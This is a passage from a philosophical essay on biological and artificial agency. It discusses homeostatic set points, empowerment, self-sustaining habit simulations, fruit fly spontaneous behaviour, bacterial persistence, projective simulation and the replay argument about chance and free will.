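An engineer typed in the robot's set point of 100. If the engineer had typed 50, charging from 60 to 80 would have raised the drive from 10 to 30 and earned a reward of −20. The robot would then have learned to avoid the charger, and would have pursued the new set point just as competently.

An animal's set points also have an outside origin, since Keramati and Gutkin treat them as parameters that evolution adjusts. But the origin of a goal mattered little in the case of the cheetah and the sheepdog. A more important difference is that an animal's set point can be wrong for the animal. Keramati and Gutkin note that an organism whose body temperature rises above 45 °C can never recover. A mutant with a set point of 46 °C would therefore die by reaching it, so the set point would be a mistake whatever had produced it.

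Their simulated agents face no such limit. In one test, 100,000 agents started 30 units away from the set point and learned to move towards it. None strayed further than 61 units from it, and Keramati and Gutkin take this as a sign that animals could learn to avoid fatal states without experiencing them. But the agents could move their internal state freely in either direction, so a large deviation was heavily punished but could not kill an agent.

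Observing where a system spends its time may not reveal a set point, since a system such as a swinging pendulum has usual states but doesn't need to be in them. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the drive is equivalent to surprise, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of finding an organism of that species in a given state. The set point is then the state in which such organisms are usually found. This is also the approach of the free energy principle, a theory on which living things act to stay in the states expected of them. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) defends the theory as a tool for modelling agents, but concedes that it can describe pendulums equally well.

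In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge look for a "truly intrinsic value function" that doesn't rely on set points. They propose empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. In a simple world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot in the middle of a grid that can stay put or move in four directions has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner it has only three different outcomes, or about 1.58 bits, and with a flat battery it has one outcome and 0 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to recharge even if nobody has specified what charge to maintain. But a designer still chose empowerment as its goal, and having more options doesn't always help a robot survive. With a full battery, it might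 have more options on a cliff path than in a shed, even though the shed is safer.

### Robots that can be damaged

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots a more physical kind of need by making them vulnerable. Engineers usually make robots tougher so that their surroundings cannot harm them. Man and Damasio's robots would instead have soft bodies that can tear or puncture, with sensors throughout the material to register the damage. Each robot would regulate its own condition much as an organism does, and learn to connect what it sees and hears with what happens to its body. They hoped that machines with something at stake would behave more flexibly, and might eventually have something like feelings.

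Thorns could puncture a soft robotic hand that picks blackberries, letting air leak out and weakening its grip. If the robot gets a reward for keeping the air pressure up, it may learn to reach around the thorns. An engineer could train a steel hand to do the same by subtracting points whenever it touched a thorn, and an onlooker might see no difference. But if someone deleted the reward, thorns would still damage the soft hand, while they would no longer make any difference to the steel one.

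This improves on the typed-in set point, but vulnerability alone does not give a robot interests. A nail can ruin a car tyre, yet nobody thinks the tyre has an interest in avoiding nails. The puncture is bad for the driver, just as the hole in the robot's hand is bad for whoever wants the blackberries. The hole would also be bad for the robot if it used that hand to plug itself in and patch its own holes. A badly torn hand could then no longer repair itself, and the robot would decline further with each new thorn. Damage to a cell likewise threatens the activity that keeps damage in check.

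Unlike a cell, even this robot would keep its shape if its battery ran out, and someone could recharge it and start it again. In 2009 the cognitive scientists Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke set out two requirements for artificial agents that reflect this difference. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, the first is that designers create conditions in which a system generates and sustains its own identity, and would fall apart if its processes stopped supporting each other. The second is that the system be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. A system that met both requirements would have a point of view from which events were good or bad. The blackberry robot could be adaptive, but it would meet the first requirement only to the extent that it repaired itself. *The Problem of Meaning* reports that the first requirement has been hard to meet with physical machines, so some researchers have looked for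 self-maintenance in a robot's behaviour instead of its body.

### Habits that keep themselves going

Di Paolo suggested giving robots "the mechanisms for acquiring a *way of life*", meaning habits, rather than life itself. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) turned this suggestion into a simulation. They compare a habit to a path across a field. People who walk there wear down the grass, which makes others more likely to take the same route, and the path lasts as long as people use it.

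The simulation contains a robot, a light and a controller. The robot's state at any moment consists of its sensor readings and motor speeds, so a robot with one light sensor and one motor has a state of two numbers. As the robot moves, the controller stores nodes, each recording a state and how the readings and speeds were changing when the robot was there. When the robot later nears that state, the node pushes the motors to change as they did before. Nodes also draw the robot back towards familiar states, which corrects small deviations.

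Each node has a weight *w* that determines how much it influences the motors. The weight changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*c*

where *c* is 1 when the robot is exactly in the node's state and close to 0 when it is far away. A node therefore gains 9 units of weight per unit of time while the robot is there, and loses 1 while it is elsewhere. To keep its weight steady, the robot must spend about a tenth of its time in that state, or a larger share of it nearby. A node that starts with a weight of 0 and gets no visits for 1,000 time units retains only about 15 per cent of its original influence.

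Now suppose the robot repeatedly circles the light. Nodes along the route push it round the circle, and circling restores their weights. If an experimenter stopped the circling for long enough, the nodes would fade and the habit would disappear. Egbert and Barandiaran point out that the habit also depends on the robot's body and the position of the light, so it isn't the same as the nodes.

In the first experiment, a training program moved a robot back and forth on one side of a light for 20 time units, and then the controller took over and continued the movement. When the experimenters put the robot back where it had started, it soon returned to the same pattern. In the next experiment, a two-wheeled robot learned to approach the light directly, to approach it with a wiggle or to avoid it. It kept up each behaviour long after the original nodes would have become ineffective without reinforcement.

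The last experiment had no training. Egbert and Barandiaran filled the controller with 5,000 randomly generated nodes and put the robot in random places. Over 100 time units it settled into repetitive movements, which they sorted by eye into five groups. One was a path around the light, shaped like a square with rounded corners. Other randomly generated robots had habits that kept them away from the light, and some habits eventually carried a robot into a state where a different habit took over. Nobody had specified any of these patterns, and the simulation contained no reward. In the later simulations of *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, the habits that formed in a robot with sight resembled one another more than they resembled those of a robot with hearing.

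The programmers wrote the rule that repetition strengthens a habit, which a critic may raise as an objection, but the rule doesn't specify whether the robot will circle the light or avoid it. The rule is more like a law of chemistry than a set point, because chemistry determines which kinds of cell are possible without specifying any particular cell.

The path across the field raises a more serious difficulty, because it also keeps itself going but is not an agent. A habit needs some further feature to have a better claim to agency. To address this, a later study at the University of Auckland applied Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions to the structures that form in this simulation. Its author argues that some of these structures qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their surroundings in ways that help them persist. The study compares this adaptation with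 two kinds of chemotaxis, one in which the cell's response to a chemical depends on its metabolism and one in which it does not.

The comparison is a good one because the metabolism-based kind is a much clearer case of a system following its own norm. The simulated habits resemble it in one respect. A habit's condition affects the movement that sustains it, because worn nodes influence the motors less. But this might equally well speed up the habit's collapse, since a robot that follows a fading route less closely also restores it less. To show that a habit regulates itself, researchers would have to find habits that do more to restore themselves when they are in danger.

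Even if some habits qualify as agents, the agent would be the habit, not the robot. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that a habit can harm the "host" that performs it and that habits can compete with each other. If the robot had a battery, a habit of circling the light might persist until the battery ran out, which would end both the habit and the robot. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency or whether agency requires a network of habits that regulate one another. The network seems the better candidate. People don't usually regard a smoker's habit as a second agent inside the smoker, but they think of a person's habits, taken together, as part of who that person is.

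*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) goes further by giving the creature no body. A cellular automaton is a grid whose squares all change by the same rule, depending on the squares nearby. The researchers searched for rules under which a moving pattern would form, hold together and recover from disturbances. Such a pattern has no built-in sensors, so it can react to an obstacle only through effects that spread from square to square. If the pattern breaks up, the creature no longer exists, whereas a robot with a flat battery does. The pattern comes closer than the habit robot to meeting Froese and Ziemke's first requirement, because the processes that move it also make its boundary. But it uses up nothing to stay together, so in an undisturbed grid it could continue indefinitely without food.

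### Does an agent need a metabolism?

Some defenders of the biological condition would say that these simulations leave out the most important thing, metabolism. In their view, an agent must have a metabolism, so no robot or program of the present kind can be an agent. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) describe the biology that makes this view attractive. In the simplest organisms, sensing and moving are metabolic processes. They work by the same kinds of material change as the processes that build the cell, and only an observer's description separates the organism's maintenance of itself from its action on its surroundings. In larger animals that depend on movement, a specialised system took over the control of behaviour. This system can work without following every detail of the metabolism, but the metabolism still has to build and feed it. A robot, by contrast, starts with a system for controlling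 behaviour and has no metabolism.

In *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, Meincke (2018) replies that the argument does not show that agency requires metabolism. She agrees that organisms and existing robots differ in important ways, but finds neither empirical nor conceptual support for inferring what agency could be from the agents that people happen to know.

Meincke's reply works well against anyone who argues only from examples. All the undisputed agents on Earth metabolise, but they also share common ancestors, so they are a small sample of what might be possible. Her reply is less effective against the argument from closure, on which nothing can be good or bad for a system unless it has processes that must continue for it to exist. Meincke could accept this and still deny that the processes must be chemical, but she would then have to describe another kind of process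 that does the same job. The blackberry robot that patches its own hand is a start, although it would need spare material. A robot that took in material, used it to rebuild its parts and got rid of the waste would have something very like a metabolism.

Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes the simplest agent that people know of, which might be a bacterium, from the simplest agent that could exist, whether in a laboratory or at the origin of life. Finding the second means working out the least organisation and the simplest materials that could produce agency. This allows for Meincke's point, since such an agent need not look like any living thing. But Moreno doubts that engineers can find it just by building things. He thinks they will also need to study how biology produced agents, because that history explains puzzling borderline cases and holds lessons for making agents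 artificially. If he is right, a chemist trying to make a simple cell from scratch may be closer to a synthetic agent than an engineer adding a battery gauge to a robot, even if the robot behaves far more impressively.

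## The fruit fly: what living things do with chance

Ashby's homeostat picks new wirings at random, and *E. coli* tumbles in a largely random direction. Animals also vary their behaviour from moment to moment, even when nothing around them has changed. Biologists have often treated this variation as noise, the result of small disturbances in an imperfect nervous system. *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (Maye, Hsieh and colleagues, 2007) tested that view on the fruit fly *Drosophila*.

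### A fly with nothing to respond to

The experimenters glued each fly to a small copper hook and hung it from a meter in the middle of a cylinder 58 mm across. The fly could beat its wings but not turn. The meter recorded the twisting force of its attempts to turn, or yaw torque, 20 times a second. Each flight lasted 30 minutes, giving about 36,000 readings per fly.

The experiment used three groups of 13 flies. The main group saw only an evenly lit white wall, and nothing the flies did changed the view. The second group saw a single black stripe, and a motor rotated the wall in response to each fly's torque, so the fly could steer by the stripe. The third group could also move the wall, but their wall had an even pattern of dashes and no landmark.

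Free-flying fruit flies move fairly straight and then turn suddenly, by up to 90° in a twentieth of a second. Tethered flies attempt the same turns, which appear as spikes in the torque. The flies facing the blank wall produced spikes at irregular intervals. If a fly's brain merely converted inputs into outputs, a constant view should have led to constant behaviour, and any variation would be noise. Maye and colleagues call this the "robot-hypothesis". They tested it by checking whether random processes could produce similar intervals.

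In the simplest such process, a Poisson process, a spike is equally likely at every moment, whatever has happened before. Long gaps between spikes are rare. If the average gap were 2 seconds, fewer than 1 in 100 would last over 10 seconds. All three groups of flies had more long gaps than a Poisson process would produce.

A Cox process is more flexible, because the rate of spikes also varies at random. It produced a mixture of short and long gaps like the flies', but not in a similar order. Maye and colleagues calculated a number for each fly that depended on the order of its gaps, then shuffled the gaps 1,000 times and recalculated it. Shuffling rarely gave the original number for the flies, but it made no clear difference to the Cox process. The length of a fly's next gap therefore depended partly on earlier gaps.

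The most complex random model was a cascade of ten Poisson processes, each influencing the rate of the next. One version produced correlations between gaps far apart in time, but they were weaker than those in real flies.

Maye and colleagues also used a program to predict the second half of each recording of the flies' behaviour from the first half. Its predictions improved when it gave more weight to past moments that closely resembled the current one. This suggests that the torque came from a nonlinear system, in which the effect of a small change depends on the system's current state. The predictions were much better for the raw torque than for the gaps between spikes.

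Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator" that generates turns by itself. The turns were not a fixed response, since there was nothing to respond to, and their order showed that they were not just noise. The initiator might have evolved for searching. In the flies that saw dashes, the mix of short and long gaps between turns was close to the theoretical best for finding scarce and scattered targets.

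The evidence against the three random models is good, but Maye and colleagues go too far when they say that their forecasts exclude "all essentially stochastic models". A very noisy nonlinear system might have passed the same test. They also failed to build a model that behaved like a fly. When they adjusted a simulation of three linked nonlinear generators until its output looked like a fly's, the forecasting test no longer detected any nonlinearity. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence against some explanations of the turns than for any other.

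### Later tests

Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023), in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, reanalysed data from the experiment by estimating the length of the shortest computer program that could generate each fly's sequence of turns. A random sequence cannot be generated by a program much shorter than itself. The flies facing the blank wall were the furthest from random of the three groups. This supports the original analysis but does not replicate it, because it used no new flies.

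Other experiments suggest that the brain adds variation of its own. Tethered flies turn their heads to follow a moving grating, and the movement varies from trial to trial. According to *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, the neurons that detect the motion vary too little to explain this, so the extra variation presumably arises further along, in the central brain.

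But spontaneous turns may be uncommon in ordinary flight. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, found that a single quantity calculated from what a fly sees could explain 93% of its decisions to turn. This is compatible with the earlier result, since Maye and colleagues had removed everything a fly would normally react to. Walking flies can be predictable too. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of locomotor decisions in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that, long before a fly reached the junction of a maze, its sideways position in the arm predicted which way it would turn.

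Flies also differ from one another. In *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival*, male flies raised with spiders varied more in their preference for turning left or right than males raised without them (0.11 versus 0.08 on the study's measure of spread). Neither group favoured one side overall. A predator that learned one fly's habits would therefore learn little about another's.

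### Bacteria that spread the risk

Genetically identical bacteria can also differ. *Cellular Decision Making and Biological Noise* (Balazsi, van Oudenaarden and Collins, 2015) calls it "cellular decision making" when cells with the same genes and environment take on different, heritable states.

Some *E. coli* cells, for instance, stop growing even when food is plentiful. Penicillin and similar antibiotics kill bacteria while they are building new cell wall, so these dormant cells often survive. Once they start growing again, their descendants are as vulnerable as the original population, which shows that the survivors are not resistant mutants. In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues filmed single cells of a strain that produces unusually many survivors, and found that the survivors had been growing slowly before the antibiotic arrived.

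In one mechanism, a toxin called HipA stops growth, and an antitoxin called HipB binds to the toxin and disables it. A cell contains few copies of many of its molecules, so their numbers fluctuate by chance. If a cell happens to have more toxin than the antitoxin can disable, it becomes dormant.

Suppose that 1,000 bacteria double every day for ten days, and that an antibiotic then kills every growing cell. If all of them grow, there are 1,024,000 on the tenth day and none on the eleventh. If a random 1% are dormant each day, the population multiplies by 1.99 a day instead of 2 and reaches about 974,000, of which about 9,700 survive the antibiotic. Random dormancy slows growth slightly, but it can keep the population from dying out when conditions turn bad.

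This variability is useful, but it hardly shows that an individual bacterium decides anything, because a cell becomes dormant without detecting a threat or comparing options. The antibiotic selects which cells survive, and the benefit goes to the lineage, since a cell that becomes dormant in safe surroundings gains nothing and loses time. Genes do affect how often cells become dormant, so natural selection can adjust that rate.

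### Antibodies by trial and error

In the immune system, the selection happens inside one body. B cells make antibodies, proteins that bind to particular shapes on microbes. *May the Odds Be Ever in Your Favor* describes two ways these cells vary their antibodies. They assemble the antibody genes from different combinations of inherited segments, and an enzyme called AID later mutates those genes. AID acts mainly in B cells that have met a microbe their antibodies bind to, perhaps only loosely.

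*Was the Watchmaker Blind?* (Noble and Noble, 2017) reports that the mutation rate is then about one per 1,000 DNA letters at each cell division, a million times the normal rate. The part of the gene that shapes one half of the binding site is roughly 350 letters long, so it changes about once every three divisions. If the entire genome mutated at this rate, each division would introduce about six million errors, which no cell could survive. The cell therefore has to limit the mutations largely to the antibody genes. B cells whose new antibodies bind well survive and multiply, while the others die, so the antibodies improve over repeated rounds.

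Noble and Noble compare this with Richard Dawkins's illustration of evolution, a program that starts from random letters and arrives at the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". With 26 letters and a space, about 10⁴⁰ sequences of that length are possible. But if only the first three letters are still wrong, varying just those three leaves 19,683 possibilities. The immune system similarly keeps most of the antibody unchanged and varies the part that has to fit the microbe. It can only test whether each new antibody binds, because unlike Dawkins's program, it has no stored copy of the answer.

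### Selecting among chance outcomes

In both bacteria and B cells, chance produces variants, while the cell's organisation limits what can vary. Ellis (2020), in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain*, argues that this combination makes agency possible in a physical world. Water molecules hit each molecular machine in a cell from all directions, about once every 10⁻¹³ seconds. Some of these machines are built so that a push from behind can move them forward, but a push from the front cannot easily move them back. With a supply of energy, they make steady progress even though each push is random. Ellis concludes that small-scale randomness lets larger-scale organisation select the outcomes that serve the organism. He thinks random activity in the brain makes several next states possible, and that networks shaped by learning favour some of them.

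Ellis's paper includes a debate with the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who accepts that higher-level explanations are useful but denies that they add anything to the physics. Rovelli imagines two planets where chess is played by slightly different rules. The rules affect how people play, but only because players on each planet remember different rules, and so their brains are in different physical states. By the same reasoning, whatever selects among random outcomes is itself an arrangement of particles. Ellis replies that quantum events are not determined in advance, and that physics should have to explain the particular words in Rovelli's emails, not just their statistics.

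Rovelli claims only that physics fixes the probabilities, so the appeal to quantum events does not refute him. Selection also does not fully explain individual events. If a random fluctuation brings an idea to mind, the brain's organisation may explain why the person acts on it, but not why it occurred to them just then. But the account of selection does not depend on who is right about physics. Even if physics determined every mutation, an explanation of why B cells end up with antibodies that fit would have to include the fact that the cells with poor antibodies died.

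Raymond and Denis Noble have a similar account of behaviour. In a passage that Ellis quotes, they say organisms use chance to generate many possible responses to a challenge, then need a "comparator" to find one that fits. This would explain why a choice can be hard to predict yet make sense afterwards. Nautilus' *The Noise None of Us Can Live Without* notes that Dennett proposed a similar account of human decisions in 1978, in which a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind and the person rejects those that seem irrelevant. Someone with a free afternoon may happen to think of the garden, a museum and an old friend, and choose the museum because it is raining and the friend is away.

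The comparator is much easier to identify in the immune system than in the brain. The biologist Gerald Edelman suggested that experience strengthens some groups of neurons and weakens others, and called this neural Darwinism. Francis Crick objected that nothing in the brain copies itself as genes do. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* argues in response that copying isn't necessary, because the organism needs only a range of possible behaviours and a way to choose among them. This answers Crick but doesn't specify how the organism chooses. *Noise equals control* (2025) makes the related point that a general explanation of biological agency requires a specific mechanism, and tries to supply one with a mathematical theory connecting noise and control.

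In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (2025), Denis and Raymond Noble compare choice in living things to poker rather than chess, and say that existing algorithms cannot reproduce it. But the basic pattern is not unique to living things, since the homeostat, a machine, follows it too.

### Chaos, usefulness and control

Behaviour can be unpredictable without involving chance. Suppose a rule turns a number *x* into 3.9*x*(1 − *x*) and is applied repeatedly. Starting from 0.400, the eighth result is about 0.54, but starting from 0.401 it is about 0.44. By the fourteenth, the results are about 0.60 and 0.37. The rule has no random element, but someone who knew the starting number only to two decimal places could not predict the later results. Mathematicians call such behaviour chaotic.

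Maye and colleagues accept that the fly's initiator may be deterministic in this way. *Signatures of chaos in animal search patterns* found signs of chaos in the movements of mud snails, including sequences that began almost alike and then rapidly diverged. Chaos can be hard to distinguish from chance in an animal, because a chaotic system magnifies any random disturbance.

Whether a fly's turns are undetermined or only unpredictable may not matter to a male house fly chasing a female, who is hard to follow either way. It does matter for Steward's version of the up-to-it condition, which requires an agent to settle something that the earlier state of the world left open. If the fly's brain is deterministic, its earlier state and the fly's surroundings had already settled when the fly would turn, even though no observer could have predicted it. Maye and colleagues conclude from their result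 that flies have "genuine spontaneity". Their evidence supports this if spontaneity means that the turns begin inside the fly, but not if it means that the fly could have done otherwise in exactly the same state.

The usefulness of unpredictability is not enough either. Some people use a timer that switches their lights on at irregular hours while they are on holiday. The irregularity deters burglars, and a designer chose how irregular to make it, but nothing is up to the timer. Similarly, evolution may have adjusted how much a fly's turns vary without giving the fly any control over a particular turn. A turn that begins inside the fly could still be no more an action than a tremor is.

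Better evidence would be that a fly can change its own turning in light of the results. In the *Wings of Change* experiments, a tethered fly received heat whenever its torque was on one side of a set point, either left or right. Its torque fluctuated spontaneously across that point, so the fly could discover which side was safe, and flies learn to stay there. The fly varies its turning through its own activity and learns which turns to repeat. The cup-game program also tries options at random and repeats those that win, so this kind of control does not by itself distinguish the fly from a machine. However, the heat could injure the fly, whereas losing the game does not harm the program.

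## Projective simulation: an artificial agent that decides by chance

Briegel and De las Cuevas (2013), in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, describe a program that chooses its actions by a random walk through its own memory. They call the method projective simulation because the program runs through possible situations before it acts. They compare its task to flight-simulator experiments in which tethered fruit flies (*Drosophila*) learn which way to turn.

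The memory is a network of clips, which are short fragments of experience, such as a sight, an action or a brief sequence of both. When the program's sensors register something, the matching clip becomes active. It activates one of the clips linked to it, which may activate another, and so on until a clip triggers an action. Each step in this walk is random, but some steps are more likely than others. If a delivery robot sees a puddle, the walk might lead to a memory of skidding and then to braking. The next time, it might lead to a memory of an empty side street and then to turning left.

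Each link has a weight, *h*, which determines the probability of a hop:

*p* = weight of the link / sum of the weights of all links leaving the clip

If three links leave a clip and have weights of 1, 1 and 2, the walk follows them with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Every weight normally starts at 1, so all the options are equally likely at first.

After each action, the program updates its weights:

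*h* becomes *h* − *g*(*h* − 1) + reward

The reward goes only to links that the program has just used. Forgetting, at a rate *g* between 0 and 1, moves every link's weight back towards 1. If the rewards stop, a program with *g* above 0 gradually returns to its untrained state.

### The invasion game

Briegel and De las Cuevas try the program on a game in which a robot guards a wall with a row of doors. An attacker stands opposite the robot, shows it a symbol, and then moves to the next door on the left or right. The robot must reach that door first. The symbols reliably indicate where the attacker will go, but the robot has to learn what they mean. Its memory contains a clip for each symbol, and each of these links to a clip for moving left and a clip for moving right.

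Suppose the attacker always shows an arrow that means "right". Both links start with a weight of 1, so the robot makes the right move with probability 1/2. If the reward is 1 and there is no forgetting, the first success raises the weight of the correct link to 2 and the probability to 2/3. The second raises the weight to 3 and the probability to 3/4. After *n* successes the probability is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after 98 it is 99/100. Mistakes bring no reward and leave the weights unchanged.

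If *g* is 0.1, the first success still raises the weight to 2, but the second raises it only to 2 − 0.1 + 1 = 2.9, which gives a probability of about 0.74. The larger the weight, the more it loses at each update. At a weight of 11, the loss would be 0.1 × 10 = 1, which cancels the reward, so the weight can never go above 11. The other link stays at 1, so the probability of the correct move cannot exceed 11/12, and the robot never becomes fully predictable, however long it trains. If the attacker alternates between two symbols, the links for each symbol also lose weight while the robot is responding to the other one, and the limit falls to about 0.85.

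Forgetting causes the robot to make an avoidable mistake one time in twelve, but it is useful when attackers change their habits. In one test, the symbols swapped meanings after 250 rounds. In averages over 1,000 simulated robots, those with a higher forgetting rate blocked fewer attacks before the swap but adapted sooner afterwards.

This is because a robot without forgetting has weights of 99 and 1 after 98 successes. After the swap, it has only a 1 in 100 chance of making the correct move, and its failures do not improve that chance. A robot with *g* = 0.1, by contrast, has weights of at most 11 and 1. Starting from those weights, ten failures in a row reduce the larger one to about 4.5 and raise the probability of the correct move from about 0.08 to about 0.18.

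### Checking before acting

In the simplest version of the model, the robot carries out whichever move the walk reaches. Briegel and De las Cuevas also describe a version in which each link has a tag that records whether it led to a reward the last time the robot used it. They call these "emotion" tags, although a tag is only a stored mark. If the walk reaches a move by a link without a good tag, the robot starts the walk again from the symbol instead of carrying out the move. After a fixed number of tries, *R*, it has to carry out whatever move comes up.

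Once the correct link has a good tag, and the other does not, the robot goes wrong only if all *R* tries go wrong. The probability of the correct move is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*

With *p* = 3/4 and two tries, this is 1 − (1/4)² = 15/16, and the limit rises from 11/12 to 143/144. With more tries, the robot would be almost perfectly predictable, even though chance would still decide every hop.

The check serves the same purpose as the rejection of irrelevant ideas in Dennett's account of human decisions. It also makes bad hops less harmful. A hop to the wrong move would otherwise let the attacker in, but with the check it usually only delays the agent while it tries again. That delay could still matter if attacks came in quick succession.

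The memory can also gain new clips from new percepts or by combining old clips. Briegel describes a two-dimensional version of the invasion game in which the robot discovers composite movements it had not used before. For example, a robot that could move up or right might combine the two into a diagonal movement. Briegel says that the random processes and the rules for combining clips allow variation around established patterns of behaviour.

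### Whose chance is it?

Briegel thinks a system can use chance in this way without being controlled by it. Randomness in a robot's motors would only make its movements erratic, but he argued in 2012 that randomness in its memory creates options, because the robot can simulate a move without making it. He developed the argument further with the philosopher Thomas Müller. In *A stochastic process model for free agency under indeterminism* (2018), they use projective simulation to argue that free agency, which they attribute to many animals as well as to people, can exist in an indeterministic world, where the past does not fix the future. In their 2025 book, *Projective Simulation in Action*, they call indeterminism a key resource for agency in general. According to Schmidtke's *Can a quantum system have agency?* (2025), they also ask in the book whether inanimate systems such as AI agents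 could act in a literal sense.

Briegel and Müller address a dilemma. If the past fixes every later event, then what an agent does today was settled before its birth and does not seem to be up to it. If the past leaves some events open, those events seem to happen by chance, and so do not seem to be up to the agent either. They think physics has given good reason to believe that the world is indeterministic, so they concentrate on the second half of the dilemma. They want to show that an undetermined act can still belong to the agent that performs it. This would not by itself explain human free will, but they regard it as a precondition.

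People can use chance without controlling the result. A traveller who cannot decide between two equally good hotels may toss a coin, but only the toss is the traveller's own act, not the way the coin lands. Briegel and Müller claim that in projective simulation, the particular result of the random walk also belongs to the agent.

Their main reason is that the probabilities come from the agent's own history. The robot's 11/12 reflects which moves it made and what happened next, whereas a coin's 1/2 has nothing to do with the traveller's past. Räz's argument that a mechanism comes to belong to an agent through learning uses the same model.

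These odds are in a good sense the robot's own, since another robot with the same program but a different history would have different odds. But this does not show that the outcome is the robot's own. Suppose two robots with identical training and weights both see the arrow, and one goes right while the other goes left. Their identical histories cannot explain the difference.

### Rewinding the world

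The philosopher Peter van Inwagen turned this difficulty into what is now called the replay argument, which can be applied to the robot. Suppose a fully trained robot, which has an 11/12 probability of going right when it sees the arrow, sees it and goes right. God then returns the whole world to its state just before the move and lets events run again, 1,200 times. The robot goes right about 1,100 times and left about 100 times. An observer who had watched all these runs would conclude that the result of the next one was a matter of chance. The original run was no different from the others, so its result was a matter of chance too.

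Van Inwagen's own examples are human decisions. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, he regards free will as a mystery because he despairs of explaining how indeterminism could support control, but he does not conclude that nobody is free.

Briegel and Müller reply that the argument leaves out the agent. It treats the act as a single step from a situation to a result, but in projective simulation the result comes from a series of hops through a memory that the agent has built up. They admit that nothing explains why a particular hop went one way and not the other, but they deny that the hop is an accident, because it has a function in the agent's memory and its odds reflect the agent's past. They contrast this with an agent that calculates the odds of each action and then tosses a coin to choose, which would subject the agent to an outside source of chance.

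The number of hops cannot make much difference, because the robot in the invasion game needs only one. Larger networks involve more hops, but one can still work out the overall odds. Suppose a percept leads to clip A with probability 3/4 and to clip B with probability 1/4. From A the robot goes left with probability 2/3, and from B with probability 1/3. The probability that it goes left is therefore

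3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12

A single draw with a probability of 7/12 would produce the same behaviour. Briegel and Müller accept that one can summarise a simple agent this way, but say the summary leaves out what actually happens. That is true, but a longer series of chance events doesn't necessarily involve more control. A ball that falls through twenty rows of pins has no more control over where it lands than one that falls through two. The robot differs from the ball because its weights change in response to the results of its moves, and this is equally true if it makes only one hop.

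It is also hard to see why the source of chance has to be inside the agent. Suppose the robot gets its random numbers by cable from a device in the next room. Its weights, network and learning are unchanged, and it behaves as before. If the random walk belonged to the robot when the device was inside its casing, it should still belong to the robot when the device is next door.

Briegel and Müller also object that no real agent could go through a well-defined replay, because it constantly interacts with its surroundings. A cosmic ray, for example, might hit it in one run but not in another. But van Inwagen can include the surroundings in the world that God restores. If a cosmic ray then arrives in only some of the runs, its arrival is one more chance event that the agent doesn't control.

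The philosophers McCall and Lowe had given a similar reply about human decisions. In their example, Jane is choosing between two holidays. If she deliberated again from the same starting point, she might weigh her reasons slightly differently and choose the other holiday. Either choice would be rational, and she would have reached it by careful thought rather than by anything like a coin toss.

*Bad luck once again* responds to their account by arguing that treating a decision as a process does not help, because nothing except chance explains the choice itself. The objection is right that if Jane started from the same point both times, her earlier reasons cannot explain why she chose one holiday over the other. But it does not follow that she had no control. Her reasons explain why she chose a holiday she would enjoy rather than any of the hundreds she would have hated. Similarly, the robot's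 training explains why it usually blocks the attacker, even though it does not explain why the robot failed on a particular occasion.

### Potter on luck

Potter (2025) gives the most detailed recent reply to the replay argument in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, in a chapter written with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell. Potter accepts that any series of replays would produce some proportion of each result, but he sees no reason to think that this proportion would reveal odds that existed before the person began to deliberate. For such odds to exist, he argues, the person's brain would have to encode in advance a set of possible responses, with a weight for each, for every situation the person might meet. There are far too many possible situations for that, so people have to work out how much each reason matters while they are deliberating.

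Briegel and Müller cannot use this reply to defend projective simulation, because the robot's weights are in its memory before the arrow appears and a programmer can calculate the odds of each action from them.

The reply is less convincing than it looks even for brains, because a system can have definite odds in a vast number of situations without storing the odds for each one. Suppose a program describes each situation by twenty features, such as rain, each present or absent. There are over a million possible situations, but the program needs only twenty weights, one for each feature, and a rule for combining them into a probability. A brain is far more complicated, but the number of possible situations does not show that it has no odds in advance.

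In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, Goff raises a related difficulty for Mitchell. Quantum mechanics gives an exact probability for each location where a measurement might find a particle, but doesn't predict which it will be. Goff thinks that if physics also fixed the probability that he would water his dragon tree, it would constrain him no less than if it fixed whether he would water it. This seems too strong, since a person who is equally likely to do either of two things at least has two possibilities. But fixed odds do raise the question of whether they are up to the person. Briegel and Müller partly answer this, because the odds in their model depend on what the agent has done before.

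Potter is more persuasive about where chance enters a decision. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart worried that if indeterminism were true, a quantum event in his brain might make him leap into the garden and eat a slug. Potter objects that this pictures the brain as a deterministic machine that random events occasionally interrupt. Brain processes are noisy all the time, and there is little evidence that single quantum events generally sway decisions. On Potter's account, an organism keeps this noise within limits so that what it wants to happen usually happens. It does not need to control every molecule, just as a driver does not need to control every vibration of the engine.

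*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on Potter and Mitchell's work, points out that, on their account, organisms gain control by constraining small-scale indeterminacy, so the indeterminacy does not make a choice any more up to the agent. The invasion game supports this criticism. When a fully trained robot gets a second try, its error rate falls from 1 in 12 to 1 in 144. It has more control over whether it blocks the attacker because chance has less influence on its final move.

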